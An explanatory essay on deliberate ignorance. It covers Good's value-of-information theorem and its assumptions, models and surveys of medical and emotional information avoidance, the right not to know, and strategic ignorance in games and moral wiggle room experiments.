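# Deliberate ignorance: when choosing not to know is rational or strategic

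## What deliberate ignorance is, and why free information normally helps

Deliberate ignorance is the conscious choice not to seek or use information. In 2007 James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but chose not to learn whether he carried a particular genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Since the sequencing was already under way, the answer would have cost him almost nothing, and it might have mattered a great deal to him. According to the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance*, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel began their 2016 essay *Homo Ignorans* with this story. They wrote that psychologists had paid little attention to ignorance, and least of all to deliberate ignorance.

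Watson's choice is puzzling because it seems irrational under decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a rational person worse off on average. Yet people often turn down free information, and not all of them seem irrational. Either they are making a mistake or one of Good's assumptions does not hold for them.

Hertwig and Engel defined deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice, by one person or by a group, "not to seek or use" information. This excludes people who lack information by accident, because they never heard of it or forgot it, and people from whom someone else hides it, such as the customers of a company that buries a damaging study. The definition covers both people who never get the information, like Watson, and people who already have it but try not to use it, like a juror whom the judge tells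 to disregard some testimony.

Within this definition, they were most interested in cases where information costs little and could bring large benefits. Someone who declines to pay $5,000 for a survey of a $3,000 boat is also deliberately ignorant, but her choice needs no new theory because the survey costs more than the boat.

### Six functions

Hertwig and Engel identified six functions that deliberate ignorance serves for those who choose it. One is to regulate emotion and avoid regret, which covers Watson's refusal. Bad news hurts, and so does learning what one has missed, so some people never check the current value of a house they failed to buy. Other people want suspense or surprise. A football fan who has recorded the afternoon's match, for example, avoids the news until evening. Ignorance can also improve performance. A forecaster may leave most available variables out of a model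 because a model that fits every quirk of past data tends to predict new cases badly.

The strategic function has four subtypes. A negotiator may gain a bargaining advantage by not learning how far her client would give way, since she then cannot reveal it. A smoker who overestimates the risk of lung cancer may avoid the true figure for self-discipline, because a lower number would weaken his resolve to quit. A shopper who does not ask who sewed a cheap shirt avoids the responsibility he would feel if he knew. A manager who never opens the safety file may hope to avoid legal liability.

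Ignorance can also serve impartiality and fairness. In the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, Engel gives the legal example that an employer must not ask a job applicant whether she is pregnant, and that she may lie if asked.

The remaining function, managing information overload, fits a little awkwardly with the others. Hertwig and Engel concentrated on information that is almost free, but here people refuse information because it takes attention. An article may be free to open and still take ten minutes that the reader cannot spend on anything else. Somebody who follows one newspaper and ignores the rest may well think that the rest contain useful things, but she has only so many hours. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, counts the effort of processing and storing information among its costs, along with the delay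 that thinking imposes. He points out that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, and that a driver who sees a red light should not think for long before braking. "Free" information therefore means information that is free to obtain. Standard theory can easily explain why people decline some of it to save attention, just as it can explain why they decline to buy something.

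### The 2020 volume and its critics

Hertwig and Engel next took the subject to the Ernst Strüngmann Forum in Frankfurt, where economists, psychologists, lawyers, anthropologists, historians, computer scientists and others met from 17 to 22 March 2019. The two edited the resulting book, *Deliberate Ignorance: Choosing Not to Know* (2020).

The volume also classified cases by who chooses the ignorance and who is affected by it. Each can be an individual or a group. Watson chose for himself. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War, was a collective choice with collective effects, because its opening articles referred to oblivion and amnesty for what the parties had done to one another. A legislature that forbids employers to ask about pregnancy is a group choosing ignorance for individuals. An individual can also choose for a group, as when an experimenter adopts a double-blind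 protocol that keeps doctors, patients and data analysts from knowing who received the drug.

The grid is helpful, but it raises the problem of who counts as "oneself". In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser gives the example of a state that censors the internet. This is deliberate ignorance if "the state" means the whole society, which is then keeping itself ignorant, but not if it means the government, which is keeping others ignorant. Companies pose a related problem. Kornhauser imagines a sales manager who sends false figures to the finance chief, who passes them on in good faith to the chief executive, who announces them. It is unclear whether the company knew about the fraud, because no single person has all the information that a finding of responsibility would need.

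Joachim Krueger and colleagues, reporting for the Forum's group on whether deliberate ignorance is good or bad, held that it is "neither categorically bad nor good" and offered criteria for judging cases. Historical evidence supports this view. In their chapter on societies in transition, Dagmar Ellerbrock and Hertwig discuss the historian Christian Meier's argument that knowledge of past atrocities can feed a cycle of hatred and revenge, and that agreeing to keep silent about them can end it. That silence can also shield the perpetrators. Ellerbrock and Hertwig conclude from twentieth-century Germany that deliberate ignorance can hold a society together while weakening personal trust and confidence in institutions.

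Much of the criticism concerns the concept's boundaries. Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, doubt that people who avoid medical tests always do so consciously. A man who keeps putting off an appointment may never have decided anything, and much psychological research suggests that deliberation often follows a decision instead of preceding it. They use "deliberate" loosely in their chapter, partly because a strict definition would exclude some of the classic examples. Ignorance that arises as a by-product of another choice is also hard to classify. Kornhauser describes a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science. It is unclear whether she has chosen to be ignorant of physics, and whether the answer depends on her ever having considered taking it.

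In the report of another of the Forum's working groups, Barry Schwartz and colleagues conceded that both "deliberate" and "ignorance" are ambiguous, and offered a definition meant to identify the clear cases. That is reasonable for collecting and comparing examples, but less suitable for measuring how common deliberate ignorance is, because the count will depend heavily on whether it includes cases like the man and his appointment.

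Another dispute was whether using a rule of thumb counts as deliberate ignorance. Under the rule called take-the-best, a person choosing between two options compares them on the most important characteristic, picks the better one if they differ, and moves to the next characteristic only if they tie. She often leaves most of what she knows unused. Kornhauser suggested that take-the-best might belong among Hertwig and Engel's performance cases. The editors replied that using a simple rule of thumb is not deliberate ignorance. They seem to be right about the ordinary user, who has made no decision about any of the facts she leaves unused. But a forecaster who considers a variable and then throws it out would still count as deliberately ignorant.

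Kornhauser also proposed a rival classification, based on what the two words mean rather than on what purpose ignorance serves. A person may be ignorant because she lacks knowledge, because she has it but doesn't use it (weak disregard), or because she assumes the opposite of what she knows (strong disregard), as a physicist does when modeling a ball rolling down a plane without friction. Her ignorance can be deliberate in two ways. She may choose it directly, or she may choose something else and become ignorant as a result, like the student of economics. Kornhauser combines these distinctions into six definitions. The narrowest covers only a directly intended lack of knowledge, and the widest covers all these cases.

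Kornhauser complains that Hertwig and Engel officially adopt the narrowest definition and then use examples that need a wider one. The fairness and performance examples seem to require weak disregard, and the collective ones seem to require indirect choice as well. His criticism about disregard is a bit harsh, since their wording, "not to seek or use", already covers the juror who has heard the testimony. His point about indirect choice is stronger. Kornhauser does not claim that one of the six definitions correctly analyzes an everyday concept (he doubts that there is an everyday concept here). He thinks the choice among them should depend on which questions one wants to ask.

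Kornhauser also objects to the focus on information that takes little money or effort to get. He argues that the reasons for ignorance may be obvious when information is harder to get, but those cases still bear on the question of when ignorance is rational. He does not consider that Good's theorem gives a reason for the restriction. Under the theorem, a rational person would accept relevant information that is easy to get, so refusals of it are the cases that need explaining.

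A list of six functions is not yet a theory, because it does not predict who will decline a test or what would change their minds. Hertwig and Engel had acknowledged in *Homo Ignorans* that the reasons for wanting not to know call for cognitive and economic theories, and the 2020 volume included a section on modeling. Brown and Walasek insisted that any model must specify which quantity increases when someone refuses information. They found three candidates in the existing literature. People may be protecting the pleasure they take in a belief, keeping their beliefs consistent with one another or with their sense of who they are, or improving their decisions. In terms of the 2016 list, emotion and suspense fall under the pleasure of belief, and performance falls under better decisions, but consistency, a motive that Hertwig and Engel had largely missed, does not clearly fit any of the six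 functions.

### Good's theorem

All these models have to work against a strong presumption in favor of knowing. Good's theorem is the exact form of that presumption. Suppose a person must choose one act from a set, and can first learn the answer to some question at no cost. Write f for an act, E for an answer she might get, and p(E) for the probability she now gives to getting it. EU(f) is the expected utility of the act, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their present probabilities. EU(f | E) is the same average worked out with the probabilities she would have after learning E. The theorem, in the form in which Neth presents it, is then:

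Σ p(E) · max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and each maximum is taken over the available acts. The left side is the expected result of learning first and then deciding, and the right side is the expected result of deciding now. The left side minus the right side is the value of the information, which by the theorem is never negative.

The proof is short. Let b be the act that looks best now. Its expected utility today is equal to the average of its expected utilities after each possible answer:

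EU(b) = Σ p(E) · EU(b | E)

For any one of those answers, E, the best act after learning E must be at least as good as b, because b is still available. So max EU(f | E) is at least EU(b | E) for every E, and averaging over the answers gives the theorem. A person who has learned something can still do what she was going to do anyway, and she may now be able to do better.

The value is zero when a single act would be best whatever the answer. In every other case it is positive, and a rational person must then accept the information. Others saw this before Good. Neth notes similar arguments by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, and a 1931 discussion by Janina Hosiasson that credits an unpublished paper of Ramsey's.

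Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2. The bettor thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected payoff of ½ × $1 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50. Her best choice is not to bet, which yields $0.

But she can listen to an accurate weather report first. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. If it rains, A has a ¾ chance of winning, and if the sun shines, B has a ¾ chance. She bets on A after hearing "rain" and on B after hearing "sun", and either way she expects ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2, or $0.25. The report is therefore worth 25 cents to her, so she should give up at most that much money, or the equivalent in attention, to hear it.

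The favored horse still loses a quarter of the time, leaving her $2 poorer than if she had never listened. Good claims only that she cannot expect in advance to be worse off for learning. A report also has no value if it wouldn't change whether she bets. With these stakes, a bet is worth making only if the horse has more than a two-thirds chance of winning, so if the report raised one horse's chance only to 60 percent, she would not bet whatever the weather.

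### What the theorem assumes

Three of Good's assumptions matter most for deliberate ignorance, and the bettor can show what happens when each of them fails.

The theorem assumes that knowing is neither good nor bad in itself, so each outcome has the same utility before and after learning. If the bettor enjoys having no idea who will win, and that pleasure is worth 50 cents to her, then a report worth 25 cents leaves her worse off. Neth, like Good, sets such cases aside to concentrate on how information helps decisions.

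Free information is only sure to help if nobody else reacts to what she knows. A bookmaker who sees her with the weather report might cut the winnings from $1 to 50 cents. Even a ¾ chance of winning then gives an expected loss, so she doesn't bet and gains nothing from the report. In a negotiation, the other side's reaction can do more damage, because it can take away a deal she could have had while ignorant.

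She must also be certain that she will conditionalize, which means updating her probabilities by the rules of probability when she learns a fact. If she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that she will get the report backwards and bet on the wrong horse, she is better off not listening.

The theorem has further conditions that cause less trouble here. The information must be true, the person's preferences must stay the same while she learns, and her acts must not alter the probabilities of the events she is betting on. She must also be deciding for herself. Good showed in 1974, as Neth mentions, that the argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing. The second person will pick whatever looks best by his own probabilities, which may look like a bad choice by the first person's. The double-blind experimenter and the legislature that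 forbids a question are both deciding what someone else may learn, so the theorem is not an argument against what they do.

One can also reject the theory of rational choice that Good assumed. Risk-weighted utility theory lets a cautious person give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. Theories of imprecise probability let her hold a range of probabilities, say between 30 and 60 percent, when the evidence does not support a single number. Under either approach, a rational person must sometimes turn down free information. The proof above does not carry over because it depends on the value of an act today being equal to the average of its values after each possible answer, which these theories do not guarantee.

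Critics have mostly counted this against the rival theories. As Neth reports, Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that people who break the independence axiom, a basic principle of expected utility theory, will sometimes reject free information and are therefore irrational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein wrote in 2009 that most economists would find such an aversion absurd. Even Lara Buchak, who developed the risk-weighted theory, regards it as a serious drawback. These objections judge a theory by whether it respects "look before you leap." Neth thinks this test is unfair, since expected utility theory also fails it whenever a person is not certain how she will respond to what she learns. If he is right, we can make sense of refusing free information without giving up the standard theory.

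The next three sections each cover one of the failed assumptions. In order, they discuss the pain or pleasure of knowing, other people's reactions, and the risk that someone will misuse what they learn.

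## Choosing not to know in order to protect feelings

Many economists now drop Good's assumption that knowing is neither good nor bad in itself. They allow for belief-based utility, the pleasure or pain of holding a belief, apart from anything one does because of it. A woman who enjoys thinking she is healthy would lose that pleasure on learning she is ill, even if nothing could be done about it. Brown and Walasek describe an early model by the economist Köszegi in which a patient gains from seeing a doctor because the right treatment gives her a better future to look forward to, but she may also learn that her health is worse than she thought. She doesn't go if the likely distress outweighs the benefit of treatment.

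Ignorance can also be enjoyable. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues give the example of a murder mystery. Readers could turn to the last page at any time to learn who did it, but most don't, because suspense is much of what they enjoy about the book.

Refusing news that might be good or bad is harder to explain. Suppose a man has a 10 percent chance of being ill and worries about it a little. A test will probably end his worry, but it has a 10 percent chance of making the worry ten times as great. If worry is proportional to the probability of illness, these two effects cancel out on average, and he has no emotional reason to refuse the test. A model of avoidance therefore needs another factor, and Russell Golman and George Loewenstein propose attention.

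### A model of an HIV test

In their model, a belief hurts more the more one thinks about it, and surprising news makes people think about it more. Trimmer and colleagues apply the model to a man who can take an HIV test, and who will take medicine only if the result is positive. He refuses the test when:

p(T − U) + w·H(p) < (w⁺ − w)(−p·v)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance, as he sees it, that he is infected.
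- T is the value to him of having HIV and treating it, and U is the value of having it untreated, so T − U is the gain from treatment.
- w is the attention he pays to the question now, and w⁺ is the attention he would pay after a positive result.
- H(p) is his uncertainty, −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is zero when he is sure and highest when p is one half.
- v is how it feels to believe that he is infected. It is a negative number, and a larger negative number means a more unpleasant belief.

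The condition comes from comparing the value of staying ignorant with the value of taking the test. Staying ignorant is worth pU + w(pv − H(p)), which is the risk of untreated illness plus the discomfort of dwelling on an unpleasant and uncertain question. If he takes the test, he has a chance p of ending up with T + w⁺v. Otherwise he is healthy and has nothing to dwell on, which has a value of zero in the model. He refuses the test when p(T + w⁺v) is less than the value of staying ignorant, and rearranging the terms gives the condition above. Its left side is the expected gain from treatment plus the relief of no longer wondering, and its right side is the expected distress from thinking more about something horrible.

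Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1, the gain from treatment is 10, w = 1 and w⁺ = 3. H(p) is then about 0.33, so the left side is 0.1 × 10 + 0.33 = 1.33. If v is −5, the right side is 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1, so he takes the test. If v is −10, the right side is 2, so he refuses the test and would give up as much as 0.67 units of value to avoid finding out.

The same man might change his mind if the question became harder to ignore. Suppose a friend falls ill, and w rises to 2 while w⁺ stays at 3. The left side is then about 1.65 and the right side is 1, so he takes the test. He already thinks about HIV a good deal, so a positive result would add less to that. This prediction is useful because one might expect a reminder of the danger to make a frightened man more avoidant. But the model does not explain what makes a question salient, so a researcher who can choose w after seeing what people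 do can fit the model to almost any behavior.

Other economists explain avoidance by optimism. Trimmer and colleagues contrast the two approaches using Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting. A person who follows the rules of probability must put her risk at 50 percent until she takes the test, and at 0 or 100 percent afterwards. In the optimism models, she can believe whatever she likes until she is tested, including that she is safe. That belief comforts her but leads to bad decisions, because someone who believes she is safe will not prepare for illness or seek treatment. The man in the HIV example knows his odds and prefers not to think about them, so his refusal is easier to defend as rational.

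Brown and Walasek think many models also neglect the difference between receiving bad news and living with it. A woman deciding whether to collect a test result may vividly imagine sitting in the doctor's office but give little thought to how she will feel a year later, once she has adapted. If she refuses the result for this reason, she is giving too much weight to a short period of distress, and her choice may be a mistake even when judged only by how she will feel.

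### Would you want to know?

*Cassandra's Regret*, by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, measured how common such refusals are through home interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. The samples matched each country's population in age, gender, region and size of town. Everyone answered the same ten questions, five about bad events and five about pleasant or neutral ones.

| Would you want to know ... | Germany: "no" (%) | Spain: "no" (%) |
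|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| when you will die? | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| how a football match you have recorded ended? | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9 | 44.6 |
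| whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| the sex of your unborn child? | 40.3 | 34.7 |

About 1 percent of people in either country wanted to know everything. Those who refused to know one fact about death usually refused the others, but a person's answer about Christmas presents did little to predict their answer about the afterlife.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain both kinds of refusal by anticipated regret. In their theory, a person imagines how much better or worse off each possible answer would leave her than staying ignorant, then chooses the option that keeps her largest possible regret smallest. In their example, a 50-year-old could learn when she will die. She values the news of an early death at −50, of an average lifespan at 0 and of a long life at +20. Her regret could reach 50 if she asks but only 20 if she doesn't, so she doesn't ask. For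 pleasant events, the loss is the spoiled surprise. The rule leaves out probability, so a tiny chance of terrible news counts as much as an even chance. That seems extreme for a medical test with known odds, but it is more reasonable for a question like divorce, where few couples could put a number on the risk.

The theory predicts that risk-averse people will choose ignorance more often, even though one might expect cautious people to want more information. In the usual test of risk aversion, people choose between a sure sum and a lottery, and those who take the sure sum never find out what the lottery would have paid. Taking the sure sum is therefore also a way to avoid regret. On all ten questions, people who took it chose ignorance more often than those who preferred to gamble, by an average of 4 percentage points. The result was similar for risk aversion about losses on nine of the ten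 questions. People who had bought optional insurance, such as life or legal cover, also chose ignorance more often in 33 of 40 comparisons.

These differences are all in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. Most of the gamblers did not want to know when they would die either. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also did not measure how much regret people expected to feel, so a simple dread of bad news would explain their results about as well. The theory also predicts that people become less willing to know as an event approaches. Among those aged 18 to 35, 87.3 percent did not want to know when their partner would die, compared with 92.3 percent of those over 50. The researchers acknowledge that this difference might be an effect of age itself.

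Another problem is that most of the questions were hypothetical. Nobody can tell a bride whether she will divorce, so respondents gave up nothing by saying they would not want to know. The sapphire question has a different flaw. The test would cost 50 euros and the buyer could not return the stone, so standard theory could easily explain why half the respondents declined.

The sex of an unborn child is one fact on the list that doctors can provide. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a Dutch study of 210 women having amniocentesis, 31 percent of whom did not want to know. They also cite a Boston study in which researchers asked 1,340 women and their partners just before an ultrasound. In the Boston study, 42 percent did not want to know, and most of them gave surprise and suspense as the reason. So people do seem to mean what they say about pleasant surprises, but these studies cannot show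 whether nine in ten people would really turn down the date of their death.

### Portfolios and secret police files

Investors regularly face bad news, and some seem to avoid it. *The Ostrich Effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found that Scandinavian investors looked up their portfolios less often when markets were flat or falling than when they were rising. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in American retirement accounts, where logins fell by 9.5 percent after market declines. But the British investors studied in *The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi and colleagues, 2014) checked more often after both rises and falls.

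An investor who doesn't log in after a bad day usually already knows that the market fell. She avoids seeing her exact loss and having to think about it, which is close to what Golman and Loewenstein describe. Brown and Walasek mention a related model, by Andries and Haddad, in which investors who dislike disappointment prefer to get their news in occasional large batches rather than many small ones. But login records cannot show that anyone made a conscious choice, and some investors may have had less reason to trade.

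The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and some 200,000 informants by 1989. Since a law of December 1991 opened its archive, people have been able to apply to read what it recorded about them. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (2022), by Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock, reports a representative survey of 2,317 former East Germans. Of the 973 who thought that a file on them might exist, only 28 percent had applied to see it. By a rough extrapolation, more people have left their files unread than have read them.

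Hertwig and Ellerbrock then asked 134 people why they had not applied. The most common reason, given by 78 percent, was that the information was no longer relevant to their lives. Of these 105 people, 104 also gave other reasons, and most feared that a colleague, friend or relative had been an informant. Across the whole group, 58 percent worried about colleagues, 55 percent worried about friends or family, and 44 percent thought that reading the file might damage their ability to trust people.

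In longer interviews with another 22 people, one man first blamed the paperwork, which he had filled in more than once without sending. He added almost immediately that he did not want to be disappointed by reading who had betrayed him, and he seems to have suspected a former partner. A woman feared learning that the father of her younger daughter had informed on her, partly because it would prove that she was a poor judge of character. Many interviewees had apparently never considered that the file might clear the person they suspected.

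Some interviewees gave reasons other than protecting feelings. Some refused to read their files as a political protest, because they rejected a reunified Germany's right to control them, and others thought the Stasi's reports were unreliable. The 134 people had volunteered after hearing about the research, and none of the 22 interviewees reported severe persecution. Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who were imprisoned or abused may feel a stronger need to know who was responsible. The study therefore shows which reasons people give, but its percentages don't measure how common each reason is among everyone who chose not to read their files. It is still better evidence than the survey about death and divorce, because these people could have had the information and went without it for decades.

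### Refusing medical information

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six further datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimated that 30 percent avoided medical information or were likely to. The share was 24 percent for diabetes, 29 percent for cancer, 32 percent for HIV, 40 percent for Huntington's disease and 41 percent for Alzheimer's disease.

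The ranking fits the idea that people avoid information they cannot use, since diabetes is manageable and the last two diseases are incurable. But the ranking is not very reliable. The Alzheimer's estimate is based on three studies and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 81 percent, and even the intervals for diabetes and Huntington's disease overlap.

The predictors only partly fit the theory. Offer and colleagues found more avoidance among people who felt overloaded with information, and less among those who trusted the medical system or felt able to manage their own health. That last result makes sense in the HIV model, because a person who doubts that she can follow a treatment expects to gain less from a diagnosis. But anxiety was only weakly related to avoidance, and the perceived threat of the disease was unrelated to it. These findings count against the simple idea that people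 avoid whatever frightens them most. They don't refute the model, in which a serious disease can raise both the gain from treatment and the pain of knowing.

Fear of stigma had the strongest association with avoidance, although only three studies measured it. Someone who avoids an HIV test because of what the neighbors would think is responding to other people as well as to her own feelings. Offer and colleagues counted delays and stated intentions as avoidance, so not everyone they counted had made a deliberate choice.

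The figures for Huntington's disease depend heavily on which people are counted. According to *Huntington's disease*, a primer for physicians, fewer than 20 percent of people at risk ask for the predictive test, mainly because no treatment slows the disease. That leaves more than 80 percent untested, twice the share in the meta-analysis. The gap is probably due in part to people who say they would take the test but never do, and it also includes people who have never seriously considered it. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* reports that those who refuse mention fear of a bad result and worry about what it would mean for their children. People who choose the test often want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives. Both groups face the same odds, and it would be hard to argue that either is making a mistake.

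### The right not to know

International law protects this choice. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine entitles people to any information collected about their health and requires others to respect their wish not to receive it. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, from the same year, recognizes each person's right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic examination. The right is usually based on autonomy. Someone who learns a genetic result cannot unlearn it, and it can change how she sees the rest of her life.

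The bioethicist Benjamin Berkman argues against a near-absolute right not to know in *Refuting the Right Not to Know* (2017). He is mainly concerned with cases where doctors or researchers sequence a person's genome for one purpose and find something else, such as a high risk of a cancer that surgery or screening could prevent. In his view, autonomy does not support a strong right to refuse such a finding, because people need important facts about their health to run their own lives. The benefit of preventing a serious disease may then outweigh a wish not to know.

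This argument is persuasive for a patient who ticked "no" on a consent form without realizing that the findings might include a preventable cancer. It is weaker for someone who understood what she was refusing, because she has already used her autonomy to decide. Doctors have to explain the possibilities before they look, because asking a patient again once they have found something would tell her that there is something to know.

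A different objection is that ignorance can harm other people. In the HIV example, the man with v = −10 gains 0.67 by refusing the test. Suppose that a positive result would also lead him to protect his partner, and that this protection would be worth 10 to her. With a 10 percent chance that he is infected, his refusal costs her 1 on average, which is more than he gains. The model treats him as rational because it leaves her out. The 1997 convention does allow the law to restrict the right in order to protect others, and infectious disease is the clearest case for doing so. (Some people avoid facts precisely because the facts would oblige them to behave better, but that is a different motive from fear.)

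Genetic disease creates a harder conflict because one person's test can reveal a relative's status. A woman whose grandfather had Huntington's disease, and whose father has chosen not to be tested, has about a 25 percent chance of having inherited the gene. If she tests positive, her father almost certainly has it too. She has a right to know her status, but to respect her father's right not to know his, she would have to hide her result, perhaps for years. Letting him forbid her test would be unreasonable, so his right is better understood as a claim on his doctors and family not to tell him, though they may not always manage to honor it.

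### How a treatment would change the choice

The case for refusing a Huntington's test depends largely on the lack of a treatment, and that may soon change. On 2 November 2026, uniQure announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted its application for AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a decision. AMT-130 could become the first approved treatment designed to slow the disease.

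The evidence so far is promising but limited. After four years, the disease had progressed an estimated 44 percent more slowly in patients who received the high dose of AMT-130 than in similar untreated people from another study. However, this result was based on only 12 high-dose patients and was not statistically significant, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*.

In the HIV model, a treatment increases T − U. Suppose a woman has a 50 percent risk of Huntington's disease, with v = −10, w = 1 and w⁺ = 2 (these numbers are also invented). Her w⁺ is 2 because a positive result would surprise her less than it would someone with a 10 percent risk. With no treatment, the left side is only her relief from uncertainty, about 0.69, and the right side is 5, so she refuses the test. She would take it once the gain from treatment passed about 8.6.

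Learning before she has symptoms may benefit her much less than the drug itself does. The trial enrolled people who already had early-stage disease. She loses little by staying ignorant until the first symptoms if AMT-130 works just as well when started then. But if it works best before symptoms begin, she could lose years of health by refusing the test, and Berkman's argument about preventable disease would also apply to Huntington's.

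## Choosing not to know in order to gain an advantage or avoid blame

What a person knows can change how other people treat her, and Good's theorem does not account for this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat does not work if the person threatened cannot receive it. A kidnapper has little reason to target a family if he knows he cannot get a ransom note to them.

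### Chicken with a blindfold

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, race toward each other, and each must either swerve or drive straight. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A drives straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B locks his steering wheel so that he has to drive straight, and A sees him do it. She now gets 1 if she swerves and 0 if she doesn't, so she swerves and B gets 3.

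Now suppose A puts on a blindfold and B sees her do so. B can no longer influence her by locking his wheel, so each driver has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If B drives straight with probability q, A's expected payoff is 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q from swerving and 3(1 − q) from driving straight. These are equal when q is one half. The same calculation applies to B, so in one equilibrium each drives straight half the time and expects 1.5, compared with the 1 that A got without the blindfold.

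The blindfolded game has two other equilibria. If both drivers expect B to drive straight, A swerves and gets 1, as before. If both expect A to drive straight, she gets 3. So in equilibrium the blindfold doesn't leave A worse off, though it may not help her.

This does not contradict Good's theorem. If B drove straight half the time whether or not A could see him, she would do better to watch him, because she would get 3 whenever he swerved and 1 whenever he didn't, an average of 2 instead of 1.5. But B won't keep choosing at random once he knows she is watching.

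A's blindfold helps only if B knows about it. If he doesn't, he locks his wheel and expects her to swerve. If she still drives straight half the time, she gets 1 when she swerves and 0 when they crash, an average of 0.5, which is worse than if she had watched him. Trimmer and colleagues likewise trace strategic ignorance to situations where getting information also signals to others that one has it. Strategic ignorance is hard to use in practice because B has to believe that A isn't peeking, and anyone can claim that a message never arrived.

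### Bargaining and cooperation

Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch tested Schelling's idea in *Strategic Ignorance in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2013). A proposer chose between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more, and a responder could accept or refuse. Chance determined whether the proposer's favorite offer was also the better one for the responder, who always knew whether it was. Proposers earned more when they did not know, presumably because it is hard to resent a bad offer from someone who could not tell it was bad.

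In the 2020 volume, Christian Hilbe and Laura Schmid used two simple models to show that ignorance can also evolve among players who care only about their own payoffs. *Cooperate Without Looking* (2015), by Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak, describes one way not looking can be an advantage. Before deciding whether to cooperate, a person in a partnership can check how much she would gain by cheating, and her partner can see whether she checks.

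Suppose, for example, that cooperating earns her 1 per round and that the partnership always has an expected five rounds left, so it is worth 5 to her. Cheating ends the partnership, and would gain her 2 in 90% of rounds and 12 in the other 10%. If she checks how much she would gain, she will cheat whenever it is 12. Her partner gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she cheats, so if she checks, he loses at least 1.1 per round on average, and he leaves as soon as he sees her do it. If she never checks, her average gain from cheating is only 3, which is less than 5, so she cooperates and he stays.

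This model suggests why most people want friends who help without first working out how much they would have to give up. In some experiments, a few people did avoid information about payoffs to commit themselves to being generous, but *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), which reviews these experiments, describes this kind of ignorance as rare and fragile. The experiments it reviews more often found people using ignorance to be selfish.

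### Moral wiggle room

The standard experiment comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Moral wiggle room is uncertainty about the effects of a choice that lets a person act selfishly without seeming selfish. In the baseline condition, a participant chose either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. She could give up $1 to give the stranger $4 more.

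In the hidden-information condition, she still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she did not know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the baseline or reversed, in which case the $6 option gave the stranger $5 and the $5 option gave the stranger $1. She could find out which for free by clicking a button.

A fair-minded person has good reason to click, because she can then make sure that the stranger gets $5 either way, and she will average $5.50 herself. If she takes the $6 without looking, the stranger gets $3 on average. Her ignorance earns her 50 cents and costs the stranger $2. Yet once she has decided not to look, taking the $6 seems harmless, because both options give the stranger $3 on average.

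In the baseline, 27 percent of participants chose the selfish option. When the payoffs were the same but hidden unless participants clicked to reveal them, 63 percent chose it. Of all participants with hidden payoffs, 44 percent never clicked. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people in the baseline were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

That comparison involved only 35 people, but Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with 213 participants in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, using a children's hospital as the recipient. In their study, 17 percent were selfish with full information and 55 percent with hidden information. When they drew random samples of the original size from their data, the average p-value was 0.08, so a study that small could easily have missed the effect.

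*Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could choose whether to learn how their decisions affected others, 40 percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically. The second figure is a better measure of the harm, because many of those who avoided the information would probably have been selfish anyway.

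Most of this evidence came from Western countries until Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 7,978 people, reported in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*. On average, altruistic choices were about 20 points less common when information was hidden and people could avoid knowing it than when they had full information. The size of the gap varied, but it appeared in every country.

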